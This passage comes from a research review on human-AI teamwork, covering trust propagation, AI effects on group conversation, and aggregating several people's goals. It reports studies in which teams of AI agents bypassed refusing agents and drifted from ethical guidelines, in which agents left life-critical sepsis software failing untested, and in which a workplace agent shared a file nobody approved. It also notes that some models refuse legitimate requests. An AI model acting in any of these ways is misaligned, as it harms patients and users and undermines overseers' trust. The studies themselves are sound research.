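Out of a thousand buildings, there are seven where the searcher is right and the best robot is wrong, and up to 297 others where the searcher wrongly overrules the robot. The searcher would also get very little practice in recognising the robot's mistakes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the MIT model, concludes that the AI alone will eventually outperform the team if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This happens because people combine evidence imperfectly. Someone who combined it perfectly would never make the team worse than the AI alone, and would make the team better than the AI if they knew something relevant that the AI did not. A searcher who has seen someone move behind a window can therefore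 improve a much more accurate robot's estimate, provided that the robot takes the sighting into account.

Complementarity from different roles is more durable. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, but many teams exist to do such tasks. A robot that judges danger correctly 99% of the time may still be unable to carry a casualty down a staircase. It also cannot determine from its sensor readings how much risk the searcher should accept to save time.

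## How agents change trust and conversation in groups

When a second searcher joins the first searcher and the robot, each person can learn about the robot from the other as well as from working with it. The robot can also help or disturb the relationship between the two people. Any two of the three can form a subgroup, for example when the people discuss the robot out of range of its microphone. A pair has one relationship, a group of three has three, and a group of four has six.

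The National Academies report argues that trust depends partly on reputation and gossip, and that this may matter more as AI systems gain autonomy. But the model of trust it presents covers only two parties and leaves out how distrust might spread through a network.

### How a report about a robot changes trust

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extend the Beta model of trust to teams with several people and several robots. (TIP stands for "trust inference and propagation".) Each person has a separate α and β for each robot, and expected trust is still α / (α + β). After a session of work with a robot, the person updates them like this:

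new α = α + s × p

new β = β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the robot's decisions that were right, and s and f are the amounts that complete success and complete failure would add. A colleague's report changes only one of the two parameters. In slightly simplified notation:

if the report is higher than one's own trust: new α = α + g × c × (report − own trust)

if the report is lower than one's own trust: new β = β + b × c × (own trust − report)

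The report is the colleague's trust in the robot, from 0 to 1, and c is the listener's trust in the colleague. The gains g and b, which can differ, set how strongly good and bad reports count.

Suppose the searcher has an α of 6 and a β of 2, so trust in the robot is 0.75. A colleague who has spent the morning with the robot now reports a trust of 0.35. The searcher's trust in this colleague is 0.9, and b is 5. The report is lower by 0.40, so α stays at 6 and β becomes:

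2 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 3.8

Trust in the robot falls to 6 / 9.8 = 0.61. If the searcher's trust in the colleague were only 0.3, β would rise only to 2.6 and trust in the robot would fall to 0.70. If the searcher saw the robot fail in person, f would be 3 and trust would fall to 0.55. The trusted colleague's report therefore lowers trust about two thirds as much as a failure that the searcher witnesses.

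If the colleague gives the same rating the next day, the searcher's trust falls again, to 0.55. That makes sense if the colleague has worked with the robot in the meantime. Otherwise, the searcher has counted one morning's experience twice, an error called correlation neglect that can also affect people who take advice from an AI. The colleague's rating may even be based partly on what the searcher said about the robot last week. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because a report contains only a number. It also gives no weight to agreement. A report of exactly 0.75 would leave both parameters unchanged, although a second opinion based on separate experience should make the searcher more certain.

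Guo and colleagues proved that trust in this model settles at a stable level after repeated direct and reported experience. They assume that people report their trust truthfully. In their experiment, fifteen pairs of people searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and then rated their trust in it. Their partner saw this rating before rating the same drone. To encourage truthful ratings, the researchers paid bonuses for the team's performance.

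The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the rule for reports, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107. This is good evidence that reports affect trust, but weaker evidence for this formula. The full model has two extra parameters for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues measured its errors on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The simpler model was also unlikely to fit as well, because it cannot change a person's trust in a drone during sessions when someone else is using it.

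### Distrust spreads more easily

In *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 40 people working in pairs of linked teams. In each team, two people and an AI flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft together. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people formed their view of the AI mainly by working with it, but word of mouth mattered more between teams, especially when it was negative.

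The TIP model would predict some of this even if people gave good and bad reports equal weight. If a searcher's trust is 0.75, a colleague's report can be at most 0.25 higher but up to 0.75 lower. With both gains at 5 and a trust of 0.9 in the colleague, the best possible report raises the searcher's trust to 0.78 and the worst lowers it to 0.53. The model also suggests that hearsay has more effect on people in another team because they have little or no experience of their own to offset a bad report. If the searcher had ten times as much experience (α = 60, β = 20), the colleague's report of 0.35 would lower trust only from 0.75 to 0.73.

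People in the linked teams also favoured their own side when they judged whoever was spreading trust or distrust. Forty people is a small sample for this kind of study, because people who influence each other do not provide independent evidence. It is also unclear how much the spread of distrust harms the work. Duan's CV lists a follow-up as under review, and its title, *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*, suggests that trust and distrust can spread without a matching change in performance.

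*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) combines an online experiment with an observational study in which people worked with an embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted a participant's own trust in it. This relationship disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy, much as a low c reduces the effect of a report in the TIP model. The observational study alone could not show that one teammate influenced the other, because two people who see the same AI do well will both tend to trust it. The experiment makes that explanation less likely.

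In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a confederate hired to express high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The study links lower trust to more copying of words and interprets this as a response to uncertainty. If so, similar wording in a group is weak evidence that its members trust each other.

Trust can also spread from one agent to another. Chung and Yang (2026), in *System-Wide Trust (SWT) Versus Component-Specific Trust (CST)*, found that people differed widely in how their view of one agent affected their view of another. Some came to see the two as more alike, while a smaller number exaggerated the contrast between them. A searcher in the larger group might trust a good ground robot less after a drone had failed. The TIP model doesn't allow for this because it updates trust in each robot separately.

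Distrust of an agent seems less likely to spread to its human teammates. In Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues' *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (2023), an AI teammate's unethical actions lowered trust in the AI but mostly left trust in the human teammate unchanged. Trust in the AI returned to its original level by the third mission.

### Trust as a property of the team

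If a group has to decide how much work to give a robot, it may need one figure for everyone's trust. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, use the average:

team trust in a robot = (sum of the members' trust in it) / (number of members)

A team's average trust can hide subgroups that trust the robot to different degrees. Two searchers who each have a trust of 0.55 have the same average as a pair at 0.90 and 0.20. In the earlier example, a searcher should enter a building that the robot reports as clear only if the report has more than a 0.6 chance of being right. If people treat their trust as that chance, both members of the first pair will wait. In the second pair, one will go in and the other will wait, so the outcome depends on who reaches the door. A team therefore needs to know the spread of its members' trust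 as well as the average.

Obi and colleagues simulated teams of two, five and ten people, each with an equal number of robots. Methods that took trust into account generally allocated tasks better in the large teams than in the small ones. However, the small teams worked on flat ground, the medium ones on rough ground and the large ones among dense obstacles, so it is unclear whether trust was more useful because the teams were larger or because the ground was harder. The simulation also had no human participants.

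*Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) summarises Dutch research in which members of two-member teams reported more trust in a human teammate than in an AI one. In three-member teams, people rated human and AI members as similarly trustworthy. Results about trust in pairs may therefore not carry over to groups.

### What people say to each other

An agent that talks can change a group without anyone discussing it. Nia Nixon and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), with about 80 undergraduates in 33 groups. Each group had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers after a climber in a storm. Partway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 17 groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an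 AI that took part as a peer named "Clever Lamarr". The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model.

The researchers scored each message by how closely it related to earlier ones. The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students did not ignore the AI, and it responded to others about as much as they did. But they responded to each other's contributions less than students in all-human groups did. They averaged 0.065 for responding to others, compared with 0.098 in the all-human groups, and 0.068 for how much others responded to them, compared with 0.099. They also reported lower status, meaning they felt they had a less equal share in the discussion. Their sense of belonging was lower too, at 4.58 compared with 5.27, although this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

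Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). If each of the 16 groups counts as one observation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.81 to −0.03. Causation could also run in the other direction, since an AI that replies readily will take up more of the conversation when two students say little to each other.

A more basic problem is that the groups with an AI had one fewer person. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that this alone can change how people participate, and that the study had no strong measure of the quality of the groups' decisions. With only two students sharing the conversation, each might be expected to say more, but each said less, which suggests that group size is not the whole explanation. A comparison with pairs of students without an AI would have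 shown how much of the difference came from the missing person.

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports the same pattern in a very different task, in which teams piloted a craft. The AI talked more often and for longer than its human teammates, but all-human teams talked more overall. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, ran two randomised experiments and found that exposure to an AI changed the language people shared with each other, what they attended to and how cohesive they were. These effects held across tasks and AIs of differing quality, so they do not seem to depend on a particularly bad agent.

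Unlike the groups above, which were formed for experiments, the teams studied in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) already existed at a large technology company. Over five months, an agent joined the chats and documents of more than 20 teams and posted over 11,000 responses. It could act without being asked, for example by filing bugs, scheduling meetings or sending private messages. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

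The agent handled some interactions between people well. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the discussion to move to a side thread. But it also mistook lively debate for conflict. One interviewee described it offering to arrange a meeting between people who were just adding points of view, when "we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat." Another noted that such an offer creates an obligation, because someone then has to turn down a meeting that neither they nor their colleague wanted.

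The agent also changed where people talked. One person had left an unfinished poster in a shared folder and told the team it was coming along well, and the agent promptly posted the link. It had permission to read the file, but nobody had agreed to show it to the team. Some people moved sensitive conversations about hiring to channels the agent couldn't see. This protects confidences but creates a subgroup whose decisions the agent doesn't know about, so its information about the team goes out of date.

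People reacted in opposite ways when the agent objected privately to how someone had spoken. When an engineering lead told the agent to stop talking in a team channel, it sent a private message asking the lead to give such feedback privately in future. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the team. In another team, the agent took a joke literally and privately objected to its tone, and a colleague of the person who made the joke was "freaked" out. The researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show how such problems arise but not how common they are.

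### The label and the behaviour

People might treat each other differently just because they know that one member of their group is an AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested the effect of labelling a member as an AI separately from the effect of its behaviour. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. Each contributed token therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, but 1.5 to the group as a whole. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 150 tokens, while a player who gave nothing when the others gave everything ended with 212.5.

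Mutzner and colleagues told some groups that the fourth player was a person and others that it was an AI. In both conditions, the fourth player was a bot that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Across the 236 participants in the final sample, those told it was an AI contributed 0.4 tokens less on average than those told it was a person, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The researchers conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than five tokens. Their analysis accounted for repeated choices by the same person but apparently not for three participants sharing each group, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

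The label also had little chance to affect behavior. Players could not talk and saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the AI had done and had little reason to treat it differently. Patterns of contributions largely overlapped even when one bot gave everything and another gave nothing. The researchers accept this limit and cite a 2025 study by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines.

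This result is compatible with Nixon's, because Mutzner and colleagues changed the bot's name but kept its behaviour the same, while Nixon compared groups with and without a talkative AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that AI personas changed team dynamics even when people did not detect them. Telling people which member is the AI is worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not by itself stop a talkative agent from crowding them out of the conversation.

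### Adding an agent or replacing a person

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment published in *Organization Science* in 2026. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

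In the table, quality and the change in positive emotions are in standard deviations, relative to people working alone without AI. The last column gives the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth.

| Condition | Quality | Positive emotions | In the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.27 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | 7.7% |
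| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. For someone who already has a human teammate, the relevant comparison is between pairs without AI and pairs with it (second and fourth rows). Average quality was about 0.15 higher in pairs with AI, and a larger share of their proposals were in the top tenth, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.24 and p = 0.19).

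The AI also seems to have made the pairs more balanced. Pairs without it tended to write proposals that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, which suggests that one partner's outlook had prevailed. More of the proposals from pairs with AI fell in between. But pairs without AI were better at recognising their own best idea, choosing it from their five candidates about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. The researchers suggest that people examine ideas less critically when an AI tends to approve of them, but they did not test this explanation.

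Nixon's groups and these pairs with AI each consisted of two people and an AI. But Nixon's comparison groups had three people, while those in the Procter & Gamble experiment had two. If a third person enriches a conversation more than an AI does, replacing that person with an AI could look harmful while adding the same AI to a pair looked helpful. An experiment could separate these effects by observing groups of two and three people, each with and without the same agent.

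The AI's role also differed. Nixon's AI took part in the chat, where its messages competed with the students' for attention. The professionals consulted their AI when they wanted to, while one partner shared a screen. They had also had an hour of training with it and had to produce a concrete proposal, whereas the students had to argue about what rescuers owe a reckless climber. Any of these differences could explain why the professionals enjoyed the work more and the students felt less heard.

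The two outcomes need not conflict. In the Procter & Gamble study, researchers asked participants about their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress. Someone can leave a session excited about a product and still have listened less to their partner. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so they could test this by scoring the transcripts with Nixon's measures.

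### The agent's role over time

Experiments that change only the agent's role give more direct evidence that role matters. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussed moral questions with a supportive AI, a contrarian AI or no AI. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well people backed up their claims. The average was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian one and 0.76 with none. Only the supportive AI made a significant difference, and the estimated gain of about 0.10 could plausibly be as small as 0.01. Since the task resembled the rescue discussion, this is some evidence that an AI can join a moral debate without making it worse. However, the study did not measure whether people felt they belonged.

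An agent's role also includes who can see its contributions. A private warning to one searcher affects that person's decision, while the same warning on a shared channel informs everyone and lets them discuss it. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) audited research on human-AI teams and found that most reports did not identify the audience for the AI's output. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a result concerns one person who received advice or a group that shared it. Averaging such results into one effect of "AI teammates" would hide the difference.

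The result may also depend on how long a group works together. Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between their two kinds of group widened during the 18 minutes, and concluded that the social harm was immediate. It could still fade or grow over weeks. *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions, with each team keeping the same agent throughout. In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement and raised neglected perspectives. In the other eight, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions. The teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower at the start but higher by the end, so a study of the first session alone would have favoured the challenging agent. Students' ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed faster than their ratings of collaboration, and followed what the agent had done that week. Since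 every team had an agent, the study cannot show whether teams would have collaborated better without one.

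## Whose goals an agent serves in a group, and who answers for the result

An agent that has learned one person's priorities can act on them. When it works for two people who want different things, it may have to go against one person's wishes, however well it knows what both want.

Suppose a cautious searcher with a safety weight of 0.8 and a bolder one with a weight of 0.4 search the street together. They enter each building side by side, so the robot has to give them a single recommendation. At a building where the chance of a threat is 0.3, the losses are:

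| Weight on safety | Loss from going in | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious searcher (0.8) | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Bolder searcher (0.4) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Average (0.6) | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The average weight is above the threshold of 4/7, so a robot that uses the average recommends waiting for protective equipment. This overrides the bolder searcher, who would go in. Better learning would not help, because the robot already knows both searchers' weights exactly, and it and the searchers agree about the danger. The cautious searcher prefers to wait wherever the chance of a threat is above 0.1, and the bolder one only where it is above 0.6, so any recommendation for a building between those values goes against one of them.

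### Adding up losses and taking turns

Social choice theory studies how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Averaging the searchers' weights gives the same recommendation as adding up their losses. The losses total 3.6 for going in and 3.2 for waiting, so the rule favors waiting. The argument for this rule is that it counts everyone's priorities and keeps the group's total loss as low as possible. But it assumes that a unit of loss means the same to both searchers, which nobody can measure directly.

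The rule can also favour the same person every time. If the chance of a threat is 0.3 at ten buildings in a row, the robot recommends waiting at all ten, and the cautious searcher loses 8 while the bolder one loses 24. If they waited at five buildings and went in at five, they would lose 16 and 18. Their total loss would rise from 32 to 34, but they would share it almost equally.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of people's rewards, from an egalitarian one, which maximises the reward of whoever does worst. At a single building, the egalitarian rule does not favour either option, because one of the searchers loses 2.4 either way. It favours taking turns only if the robot considers several buildings together and keeps track of whom it has already overruled.

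### Exaggerating to shift the average

If the robot has to ask for the weights, the searchers can misreport them. The bolder searcher reports 0.2, the average falls to 0.5, and the robot recommends going in. The cautious searcher then reports 1.0, which brings the average back to 0.6, and the robot recommends waiting again. When the bolder searcher lowers their report to 0, the average returns to 0.5. The cautious searcher is already reporting the maximum, so the robot's recommendation to go in stands.

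Renault and Trannoy (2003) proved in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* that such a contest has only one stable result if people know each other's preferences and each wants the outcome as close as possible to their own ideal. Most people report one extreme or the other. The result is the median of everyone's ideals and some fixed numbers that depend on how much each vote counts. For two people with equal votes, the only fixed number is 0.5, so the result here is the median of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. That median is 0.5, so the searchers go in even though their honest weights favour waiting.

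A robot can remove the reason to exaggerate by using a median from the start. Suppose it takes the median of the two searchers' reports and the fire service's own weight of 0.7. If both searchers report honestly, the result is 0.7. The bolder searcher cannot lower it, even by reporting 0, and could only raise it by reporting more than 0.7. The cautious searcher cannot raise it either.

The main objection to a median is that it can ignore a minority completely. If three searchers have weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the median is 0.8, and raising the third weight to 0.7 would not change it. With the original weights, averaging would give 0.67 even if everyone exaggerated. Renault and Trannoy defend averaging for this reason. Their example is a community where some people want Arabic schools and others want Hebrew schools, and a majority vote would fund only one kind.

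### Learning from several people at once

A robot could learn from what people do instead of asking them for numbers. With one person this works partly because the person and the robot share a reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a robot serves several people, each has a reason to act as if they liked something more than they do, because the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards while each person cares about their own.

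They apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. If people can have any preferences, a method of group choice under which nobody ever gains by being strategic must let one person choose, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random between such methods. The median rule is exempt from this restriction because a safety weight is a single number and each searcher likes a result less the further it is from the weight they prefer, but preferences about a whole task are rarely that simple.

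Fickinger and colleagues' remedy relies on the harm that a false demonstration can do to the person who gives it. Suppose the bolder searcher works alone in the morning while the robot watches. To pass for someone with a weight of 0.2, they must never wait, even where the chance of a threat is 0.8. By their real weight, going in there loses 3.2 and waiting loses 2.4, so each false demonstration leaves them 0.8 worse off. In the afternoon, they gain 1.2 at every shared building where the robot now recommends going in instead of waiting. Misleading the robot leaves them worse off overall only if the morning includes more than 1.5 such entries for each of those afternoon buildings.

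Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always the best strategy if people care enough about the direct results of their own work relative to the robot's. A smaller stake still reduces manipulation. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when a person's own demonstration matters as much to them as the robot's action. Under this approach, the work itself gives people a reason to be honest, without payments or penalties. But it protects least against manipulation when the robot does most of the work, which is when people most need the robot to have learned their real priorities.

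### Following a chain of command

The robot could instead follow whoever is in charge. If the cautious searcher leads the team, the robot uses a weight of 0.8 and recommends waiting wherever the chance of a threat is above 0.1. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because only the leader's priorities count and the leader already gets what they want. This also makes it clear that the leader answers for the decision.

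Current language models can usually tell whose instruction takes precedence, but they are less reliable at carrying it out. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on requests from simulated colleagues of different ranks. In one case, a chief executive wanted to halt development of a new model while an engineer wanted to continue and blog about it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9, on a measure that penalises both wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted.

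In another test, the models guarded confidential information such as salaries. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of requests to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on helping people who were entitled to the information. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar division among agents that represented one person in conversation with another whose interests might differ. Some models resisted improper requests and still followed their own user's legitimate ones, while others refused too many requests, including legitimate ones.

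Rank in a chain of command does not guarantee good judgement or fair treatment. A commander down the street may not know what the searchers have just seen. Yang and colleagues describe their fixed hierarchy as a test setting, not a recommendation. They argue that an agent's rules of authority should be explicit and open to audit, and that people should be able to contest its decisions. Agents that simply defer to seniority may reinforce existing imbalances of power.

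### Dividing authority by role

A team can also give different decisions to different members. The cautious searcher might decide when to enter a building, the bolder one which building to search next, and the robot where to scan. The best argument for this is that each decision goes to a member with the relevant knowledge, and the team never has to agree on a single weight.

People often say what they want done without saying who may decide what. In their report for the multi-agent research community, Mirsky and colleagues note that someone may authorise an agent to gather information but expect to keep control of important decisions. The agent then has to work out when to act, ask, wait, refuse or hand over control, taking into account how long a reply will take and what is already under way.

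Suppose the robot needs the cautious searcher's permission to send for the equipment. The reply takes 5 units of time, but the equipment takes only 4 to arrive, so it would be better to let the robot send for the equipment at once and ask at the same time. But this creates a commitment, because a crew is now carrying the equipment up the street, and the robot has to call them off if the answer is "go in". Mirsky and colleagues recommend that agents keep a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the work, so that when something fails, the right members coordinate a response.

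Constant requests for approval do not solve the problem, because they burden people, and someone without the time, context or expertise to judge a request cannot give meaningful approval. Separate roles also leave some problems unsolved, because decisions affect each other. For example, the order of the buildings determines how far away the equipment is, and so whether it is worth waiting. A danger to the whole street, such as a gas leak, may also fall outside everyone's role.

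### Leaving the disagreement to the people

The robot could also report its estimate, point out that the searchers' priorities lead to different choices, and let the searchers decide, since they bear the risk. This also shows whose priorities prevailed, which a combined recommendation can hide.

Mirsky and colleagues distinguish kinds of disagreement that need different responses. If the bolder searcher wants to go in because they think the building is empty, the disagreement is about a fact, and the team should look for evidence. If the searchers have competing plans, they should discuss the merits of each. If they agree on the facts but weigh safety differently, neither has made a mistake, and they need to negotiate. They could, for example, agree to take turns.

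Talking takes time, and the more forceful or senior speaker may win regardless of the merits. The robot can limit the delay by raising the matter only where the chance of a threat is between 0.1 and 0.6, since the searchers agree everywhere else. If most buildings fall in that range, the searchers would do better to agree on a rule before they start and name one person who can depart from it on seeing something they did not anticipate.

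People may also come into conflict with the robot. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the form this conflict takes depends on how people think of the machine. A bolder searcher who sees the robot as a tool will question its sensors or its weights, and evidence can resolve that. One who sees it as a teammate may feel that it has taken the other searcher's side. The dispute then becomes personal, and accurately explaining the robot's calculation may not end it.

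People also resist taking orders from robots, because they doubt that a robot is a legitimate authority and fear losing their autonomy. Operators commonly deal with conflict by ignoring the machine, which wastes good advice. When the machine has the power to decide, they cannot ignore it, and a disagreement about the task can turn into resentment. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary because there is little research on such conflicts.

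### Whether aligned agents make an aligned team

Even if everyone in a team has been told the same goals, dividing the work can change which goals prevail. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams built from the same model. On 12 business tasks, the teams generally achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. For example, when some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. For Claude Opus 4.1, refusals by single agents explained only about a fifth of the difference between single agents and teams.

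*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens and how to prevent it. The experiments used five Claude models on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks. In the main programming task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient.

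The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. No software could achieve both safety and savings, so the agents had to choose between them. A single agent did all the work, while in a team, a project manager divided it among eight programmers who could not message each other.

The teams caught fewer cases, by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other programming task, agents chose news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. How a model behaves when working alone, or in one kind of team task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of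 its copies will behave in a different task.

### Why nobody fixed the problem

Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané experimented with bystanders in emergencies. In the sepsis task, each programmer built the assigned part, but the software as a whole missed patients. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data and discover this, and less likely to fix the problem when they did.

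The researchers estimated how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team did. They then repeated the estimate, holding constant whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it. If those three behaviours explain an advantage, it should be smaller in the second estimate. The figures are in percentage points and cover all five models.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage with the three behaviours held constant |
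|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The project manager made one of the eight programmer agents the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with everyone, stated what the whole system had to achieve. The lead restored testing and repair, but the document did not; it seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious.

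Together, these two remedies brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent for every model. The news teams came within a few points of that level for all models except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, whereas the lead had sole responsibility for it.

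The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker outside the sepsis task. In the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that was not statistically significant. Even for sepsis, the researchers randomised the arrangements but not the behaviours, so something else that varied with testing and repair could explain part of the result. They also treated the single agent's choice as the standard of alignment. Few hospitals would consider a team aligned with their goals if it caught every case by treating every patient, at four times the target cost.

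### Teams that include people

People can also miss problems when they share a job with a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others double-checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected. The robot marked the boards perfectly for three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students paired with the robot found 3.3.

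Both groups examined about as much of each board, took about as long, and reported feeling similarly responsible. The students with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because its test statistic (Z = −1.83) would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test. If the difference is real, asking people whether they feel responsible will not reveal the problem, and it may persist even if they are reminded of their responsibility.

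When something goes wrong, people tend to hold the human member responsible. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people across four studies about mistakes by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against applicants. Participants assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, to a human team member whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was a person, even when they imagined themselves as that team member. The researchers attribute the difference to people's belief that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does.

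That belief may weaken as agents do more. In the legal case in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, as the AI's part in the decision grew, the responsibility people assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 2.0 to 4.8. Both findings come from written scenarios and show whom people would blame, which may not be the person who could have prevented the harm.

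The gaps reported in *Aligning AI Teams* should differ in size in mixed teams, because a person may notice a failure that eight copies of the same model overlook, or may be too busy to look. The cause could more easily be the same, since a manager can divide work just as narrowly among people and agents. A safety lead is a plausible remedy in mixed teams too, but a human lead needs enough time and information to examine the whole system, and people may not accept an agent as lead if it can overrule them.

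Members of mixed teams may also disagree about priorities. The programmers in the software teams all ran on the same model and had the same instructions, whereas the two searchers disagree about how much safety matters. If the cautious searcher became safety lead, they could make the team wait at every building where the chance of a threat was above 0.1. The team would then know who was checking the whole street, but it would still have to decide whose weight on safety the lead should use.

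## Frameworks that connect trust, explanation and team processes

Suppose the searcher and the robot have agreed to work along the street from east to west. In the afternoon, the robot detects heat at the far end and goes there first, without announcing the change. The searcher reaches the next building, finds that the robot hasn't scanned it, waits, and then goes in without a scan. After this happens twice more, the searcher leaves the robot in the street and carries on alone.

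This could be a case of lost trust, a missing explanation, a gap in shared understanding or an unsettled question about who sets the order. Several frameworks are meant to connect these possibilities, but they begin with different factors, such as the structure of the work or the history of the team.

### Designing around interdependence

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argue in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that people who act together need an agreement to cooperate, usually unspoken, which the paper calls a Basic Compact. People must also be able to predict and direct each other, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. The Compact requires a member who is dropping out to tell the others, which the searcher's robot did not do. A driver rushing someone to hospital does something similar by turning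 on the hazard lights, which warn other drivers not to expect normal driving.

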